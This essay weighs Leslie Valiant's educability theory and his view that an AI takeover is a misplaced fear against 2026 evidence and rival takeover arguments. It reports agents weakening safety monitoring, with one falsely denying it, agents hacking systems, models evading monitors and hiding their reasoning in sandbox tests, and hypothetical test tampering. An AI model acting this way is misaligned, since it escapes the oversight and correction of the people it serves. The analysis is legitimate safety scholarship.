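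The more serious gap is in learning that lasts. Rothman wrote that AI systems seem to "freeze on graduation day", because conversations after training normally don't change their weights. A model can learn from examples within a conversation, and Hu and colleagues found that the models they tested did this well with a few examples but struggled with many. Most of those models were small by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence of how many examples the best current models can handle. But what a model learns within a conversation is lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it. Learning from examples is the one capacity Valiant grants to language models, and even here they differ clearly from people, who keep learning throughout their lives.

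Software can reduce the gap by saving notes and giving them back to the model later. Valiant's definition does not rule this out, and people use notebooks too. Finding the right note is hard when nobody has said it is relevant. A fair test would be to teach a system something in January and, in June, give it a problem that requires this knowledge without mentioning it. To pass, the system would have to use old knowledge for a purpose nobody foresaw, which is what Valiant values most in human learning. Current systems combine the three capacities within a single task, so "one of the three" is too low, but they do not yet match people at building up knowledge over years.

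### People absorb more than they can check

The definition of educability doesn't include any way for a learner to tell whether what it hears is true. Valiant told Carroll that he hadn't fully appreciated this weakness until he worked on the theory. A physics student can't repeat every experiment, and someone who hears about an event on the other side of the world can't go and look, so people have to decide whom to believe. Valiant's paper describes experiments in which two adults give a child different names for an unfamiliar object. Up to the age of three, children believe the more familiar adult, even one who has named things wrongly before. By five, they prefer a relative stranger who has been more accurate.

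Adults have policies of this kind too, such as trusting their own group or resisting ideas that conflict with what they already believe. They can also check a claim directly by comparing it with what they remember, looking for a contradiction or doing an experiment. These checks take time, and even with them people can't be certain about some events from centuries ago.

Valiant also has an evolutionary explanation. In his summary of the book, he argues that our ancestors could safely trust their senses because the information they got about food, warmth and shelter wasn't deliberately false. This is only partly convincing, since people could lie as soon as they could instruct one another. If educability is 300,000 years old, a defence has had a long time to evolve, and the five-year-olds' preference for accurate strangers may be part of it. A better explanation, which doesn't depend on what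 our ancestors were like, is that people can't check everything.

Schooling alone offers little protection against propaganda. The book's example is Germany, which had a highly educated population before the Second World War. Older methods also fooled people, so deepfakes are not the root of the problem. Valiant told Harvard Gazette that the only cure is to teach people what propaganda has done over the centuries and make them aware of their own weakness. He offered no evidence that such lessons work, and they could do harm if they made people suspicious of everything. If 90 out of 100 news reports are true and a lesson leads people to reject half of the 100 at random, they will reject about 5 false reports and 45 true ones. Schools that try Valiant's remedy should therefore measure whether pupils get better at telling true reports from false ones.

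### Who chooses what a machine believes

The other danger comes from whoever teaches the machine. Even when a system learns only from examples, someone chooses its training data, and Valiant told Kawasaki that this choice can give a language model a political orientation. An educable machine also takes in explicit beliefs, so its educators have many more decisions to make. People don't agree on which beliefs are right or on the best way to educate a child. Valiant said that giving machines human capabilities "won't solve anything", because people would have the same disagreements about machines.

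The comparison with schools leaves out scale. Valiant considers some diversity of belief in a population inevitable, and many different parents and teachers help produce it. A single AI model can give its answers to millions of people, so one developer's choices matter far more than one teacher's, although users can make some of those choices themselves by supplying their own documents and instructions. The disagreement is also narrower than Valiant's remarks suggest, since few people dispute the multiplication table. Where opinions do differ, developers can train a model to present several views.

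A machine that gathers information for itself must decide what to believe, so choosing good training data is not enough. In 2024 Valiant wrote that AI systems generally didn't face this problem, because human trainers selected their examples, but that a machine acting on its own would need "carefully crafted belief choice policies". Models that search the web now need such policies, because a page may contain false claims, or instructions that conflict with the user's, and the model has to decide which source to trust. Valiant doesn't say what the policy should be, and he thinks the best one depends on the environment.

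## Why he does not fear a machine takeover

Valiant expects machines to become educable, and he admits that people don't agree on what to teach them. He still sees no reason to fear a takeover, in which AI systems gain control over people against their will. He has given his reasons piecemeal, but they form an argument in five steps:

1. Intelligence consists of processes that people can understand. In January 2016 he told Quanta Magazine that these are "tangible, mechanical and ultimately understandable".
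2. Machines will run the same processes as people. In April 2024 he listed them for Carroll as learning, reasoning and taking in other people's theories.
3. Once people understand something, they can make it predictable enough to use. His example in 2016 was the physics of explosives, and in April 2024 it was chemistry and the testing of new drugs.
4. Machines will gain control only if people give it to them. He said so to Carroll, to Kawasaki in June 2024, and most plainly to Harvard Gazette in October 2024: it will happen "only if we allow it to happen".
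5. Takeover is therefore "a misplaced fear", as he told both Carroll and Kawasaki. Misuse and accidents are real dangers, as they are with chemistry and nuclear weapons.

He told Carroll that arguments for a "singularity", in which machines become superintelligent and take over, usually rest on "some sort of mysticism". His 2024 book, *The Importance of Being Educable*, has a section titled "No Technological Singularity".

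His position hardly changed between 2016 and 2024. In a Quanta interview in 2016 he doubted that AI was "different in kind" from other powerful technologies, and in October 2024 he called it "just another powerful technology". The interview came out about six weeks before AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and almost seven years before ChatGPT. Better machines gave him no reason to revise his view, because it comes from what he thinks intelligence is. In 2016 he relied on making machines predictable, and by 2024 he also relied on people withholding control from them.

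The latest of these statements, the Harvard Gazette piece, predates the AI agents of 2026. The description of Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Machine Learning Theory with Leslie Valiant* (2026) mentions learning theory, its history and advice to new researchers, but not a machine takeover.

### What he concedes

Quanta Magazine asked Valiant whether people should watch the environments in which they deploy AI as closely as the programs themselves. He agreed that the magazine had a point, and said that a system that learns from its environment may behave in harmful ways that nobody could foresee. He also told Kawasaki that it would be "absurd" to give control to a machine if we aren't sure what it will do to us. His case that people will be safe therefore depends on their understanding a machine well enough, or keeping control from it when they don't.

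Kawasaki also asked whether mankind or AI was the greater threat to human survival, and Valiant answered, "Mankind." This ranks the two threats but doesn't indicate how large either is. They also overlap, since an AI disaster could easily begin with a person misusing a machine or giving it too much power.

### Does anyone understand the machines?

In 2016 Valiant said that people will understand the intelligence they put into machines, just as they understand explosives. The history of explosives suggests that such understanding can take years. Chemists made nitroglycerin in the 1840s. In 1864 an explosion at Alfred Nobel's Stockholm factory killed his younger brother and several others, and Nobel didn't patent dynamite, which was much safer to handle, until 1867. People could learn from such accidents because a blast ends instantly and destroys only what is near it, but an AI agent can keep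 acting after something has gone wrong and adjust to attempts to stop it.

Engineers do understand the goal of training, because they choose it. They might reward a model for predicting the next piece of text, or for writing a program that passes its tests. But training adjusts billions of weights, and nobody writes the resulting rule. Very different rules can meet the same goal. For example, an agent can get full marks by repairing every faulty program, or by repairing most of them and secretly altering the tests for the rest.

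PAC learning guarantees accuracy only on average and on cases like those in training, so it doesn't rule out cheating. Suppose an agent tampers with the tests in one task out of 100,000. Its average record would be excellent, but copies of it doing 100 million tasks a day would tamper with tests 1,000 times a day. In 2017, Valiant compared deep learning to shortcuts that work without anyone knowing why.

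Running the same processes as people probably would not make machines predictable, either. Valiant told Kawasaki that people are "the least promising objects of scientific study" because outside influences change them so much, which he traced to their educability. When Quanta Magazine asked whether knowing the brain's algorithms would let computers reliably predict what people do, he called that "a very extreme scenario". Machines that are educable in the same way should be hard to predict too.

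Valiant could answer that engineers can copy a machine, put it in the same situation a thousand times and inspect every weight, none of which they can do with a person. This is a real advantage, but inspection helps only if people can understand what they see.

Researchers made progress on this in 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire estimated that about 90 percent of the neurons, or simple computing units, in one open language model have one main job, if their positive and negative activations are treated separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. Researchers had usually thought that each neuron mixes several unrelated concepts.

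Knowing what each part does is still far from enough to predict what the whole will do. If a behaviour depends on 20 neurons picked at random, there is only about a 12 percent chance that each of them has one main job. Even then, someone has to work out what the 20 do together in an untested situation.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for people to read. Newer models were also better at controlling what their reasoning showed when researchers asked them to. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute concluded that other monitoring methods can't yet fully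 replace visible reasoning. Because researchers asked for the concealment and the escapes, the results don't establish how often models would do either unprompted.

The work on neurons supports Valiant's belief that the processes are "ultimately understandable". But his argument depends on people understanding the machines they use now, and the institute's report is strong evidence that they don't understand them well enough.

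### Who gives the machines control?

Valiant told Kawasaki that people should distinguish control from other capabilities. A machine can be brilliant at chemistry without controlling what a laboratory does. Since 2024, however, companies have given millions of tasks to agents, AI systems that use software tools and work through many steps on their own. An agent that repairs a company's software needs permission to change it, and checking every change by hand would lose much of the benefit. So people hand over control a little at a time, for sensible reasons, and often without being sure what the agent will do.

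By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving (Fortune, October 2026). A few days later, it described agents that had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring (ABC News, October 2026). One of them then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI suggested that this might be harmless over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. By Valiant's rule, an agent whose behaviour its maker can't explain should not have been able to weaken the monitoring.

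These cases show that the word "allow" is ambiguous. If people allow a takeover only when they knowingly choose it, Valiant's claim is probably false, because control can also pass to machines through carelessness or a series of small permissions. If people allow whatever they fail to prevent, the claim is true of every possible takeover, so it gives no reassurance. The events of 2026 also included hacking by OpenAI agents, which Cerf (2026) discusses in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*. An agent that hacks into a system has access that the system's owner never gave it.

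None of these incidents was a takeover. People found the problems, and the company published them. Valiant had predicted accidents, and he could fairly count these among them. Jerry Kaplan still thinks the "doomers" are wrong, as he explains in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026). The incidents weaken Valiant's assumption that people will be careful more than they weaken his view that a takeover is unlikely.

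### The case for fearing a takeover

Researchers who take the danger seriously can make their case without mysticism. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, defines the singularity as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of them, and he believes its early stages have begun. Everything in such a period could be understandable in principle, but people would not understand it in time.

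The argument for fearing a takeover begins with how developers make AI systems. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses systems that are "grown" rather than "crafted". On this view, training can produce drives that nobody chose. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, described to Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 how a race between the United States and China could then end in a takeover. Competition matters because whichever side stops to check falls behind.

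Paul Christiano invented a standard method of training models on human feedback and recently joined OpenAI's board. Speaking for himself in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he estimated a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. He expects AI systems to speed up AI research itself, and he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. Confining it to a data centre might not help, because even a system trained entirely inside one could have abilities that people would have little chance of controlling. This challenges Valiant's distinction between control and other capabilities, since a sufficiently capable system might take control that nobody gave it.

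Christiano's one in three is the chance that such a system will exist, not that it will overthrow anyone. His numbers can't simply be multiplied together, because developers can combine approaches. If three approaches each had an even chance of working and failed independently, all three would fail one time in eight. But methods developed in the same few laboratories may well fail together.

Valiant could point to researchers who expect slower progress. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil puts the chance that an "intelligence explosion" will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50 percent. This disagreement is smaller than it sounds, and both think the world needs a plan. They also differ on how reassuring it is that today's models mostly seem "pretty nice". Their good behaviour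 is some evidence about future models, but weaker evidence if those models are far more powerful and have opportunities that today's models lack.

The statistician and machine-learning pioneer Michael I. Jordan would go further. He told Cerf that "superintelligence" is a science-fiction term and that it is very harmful when such talk dominates the discourse. He called many of the worried young people at AI companies naive and said many of them aren't really engineers. His criticism doesn't answer Christiano, and it applies even less to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links an essay by Pachocki to the fear that companies are racing to build self-improving systems nobody can control. In the same week, the press reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, was leaving the industry over that fear. Coxon thought things "could be out of control already"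 by the end of 2027.

Valiant can also draw support from Yoshua Bengio, who helped found modern deep learning and for years warned that superintelligent systems might deceive people and try to preserve themselves. In January 2026 Bengio said that new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin" (Goldman 2026). He proposes Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. If it works, it will confirm Valiant's belief that people can build machines they understand. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April, said critics had replied that the system might be less sound in practice than on paper and might come too late to matter.

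Valiant's best reply is that people's failure to be cautious doesn't refute his advice to be cautious. He says that people shouldn't hand control to a machine they don't understand, and the evidence from 2026 makes that advice more urgent. But he also makes a prediction when he calls the fear of takeover misplaced, and the same evidence makes that prediction less safe, because it depends on people being cautious.

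Valiant's advice is close to that of some people he disagrees with. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants developers to follow the advice in the title of Chaudhury (2026), *Don’t produce superintelligence until you know how to control it*. Valiant would apply the rule later, after the machine is built but before anyone gives it control. His version is enough only if people can still withhold control from a superintelligent machine once it exists, and he has offered no argument that they can.

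### The comparison with drug testing

Valiant told Carroll that nobody can predict whether a new drug will pass its tests, or whether the tests will catch every problem, but that thorough testing gives people some control over what goes wrong. In the United States, a company first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals, and then needs permission to give it to people. The first trial, with 20 to 100 people, mainly tests safety and dose. The next, with up to several hundred patients, tests for signs that the drug works. Larger trials, usually with 300 to 3,000 patients, normally compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment. The federal Food and Drug Administration then reviews the evidence and can refuse to let the company sell the drug.

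Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95 percent confidence. This follows from the PAC bound for a single rule, m = ln(1/δ)/ε, which comes to 3.00/ε when δ = 0.05. A million users could then include 1,000 people with the side effect, so regulators keep monitoring a drug after they approve it.

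AI testers can run three million tests without putting a patient at risk. If none failed, they could be 95 percent confident that the failure rate was below one in a million. But this holds only if the tests resemble real use, which is harder to achieve with AI than with drugs. A company tests a drug for a particular illness at a particular dose, while people use a general model for almost anything. Customers also give the model new tools and instructions after its release. Unlike a drug, a model may also recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes said it suspected this.

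Most places also have no regulator with the power to refuse a model's release. AI companies run many of the tests themselves, let outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute run others, and usually decide whether to release the model. European Union law requires developers of the most capable models to test them and reduce serious risks, but it doesn't require a regulator to approve a model before release. Human drug trials take years, while leading AI companies release new models every few months. Testing before release also comes too late for some dangers, because companies use their strongest models internally first.

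Valiant expects people to take "common sense precautions". With drugs, it took disasters and laws to establish such precautions. The United States did not require proof that a new drug works until 1962, after thalidomide, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around the world. The comparison is therefore a good argument for independent testing that can stop a release, but it makes companies' current testing of AI look better than it is.

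### A mixed economy

When Carroll asked what the biggest effect of AI on people's lives would be, Valiant predicted something like a "mixed economy", in which machines do some things and humans do others. He said nobody knows in detail how it will develop. He expected computers to do many of the things people now do, and said people "shouldn't be upset by that". He didn't discuss who would lose their jobs or who would receive the profits.

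Valiant was cautiously hopeful about machine learning in science. Carroll, a physicist, described a colleague's idea for a language model that would invent new theories by stringing together concepts instead of tokens. Valiant saw no need for anything resembling text. He thought machine learning might find new laws of physics in large amounts of data, that this was worth pursuing "for sure", and that success would depend on how researchers represented the knowledge. In mathematics, ordinary text has since turned out to be a good enough representation for language models to prove major conjectures, including his own.

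It is less clear what people will contribute. In *I don’t know if this is going to turn out well* (Boles, 2026), Michael Brenner, another Harvard scientist, argues for the value of human guidance. Clark expects automated researchers to produce results that people must then understand. Both guidance and understanding require expertise, which people have usually gained by doing the tasks that machines are now taking over.

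This also matters for Valiant's condition on control. A company that lets agents run its accounts can take the work back as long as it employs people who know how to do it. If it stops training such people, it may become unable to manage without the agents, even if it still has the legal right to switch them off.
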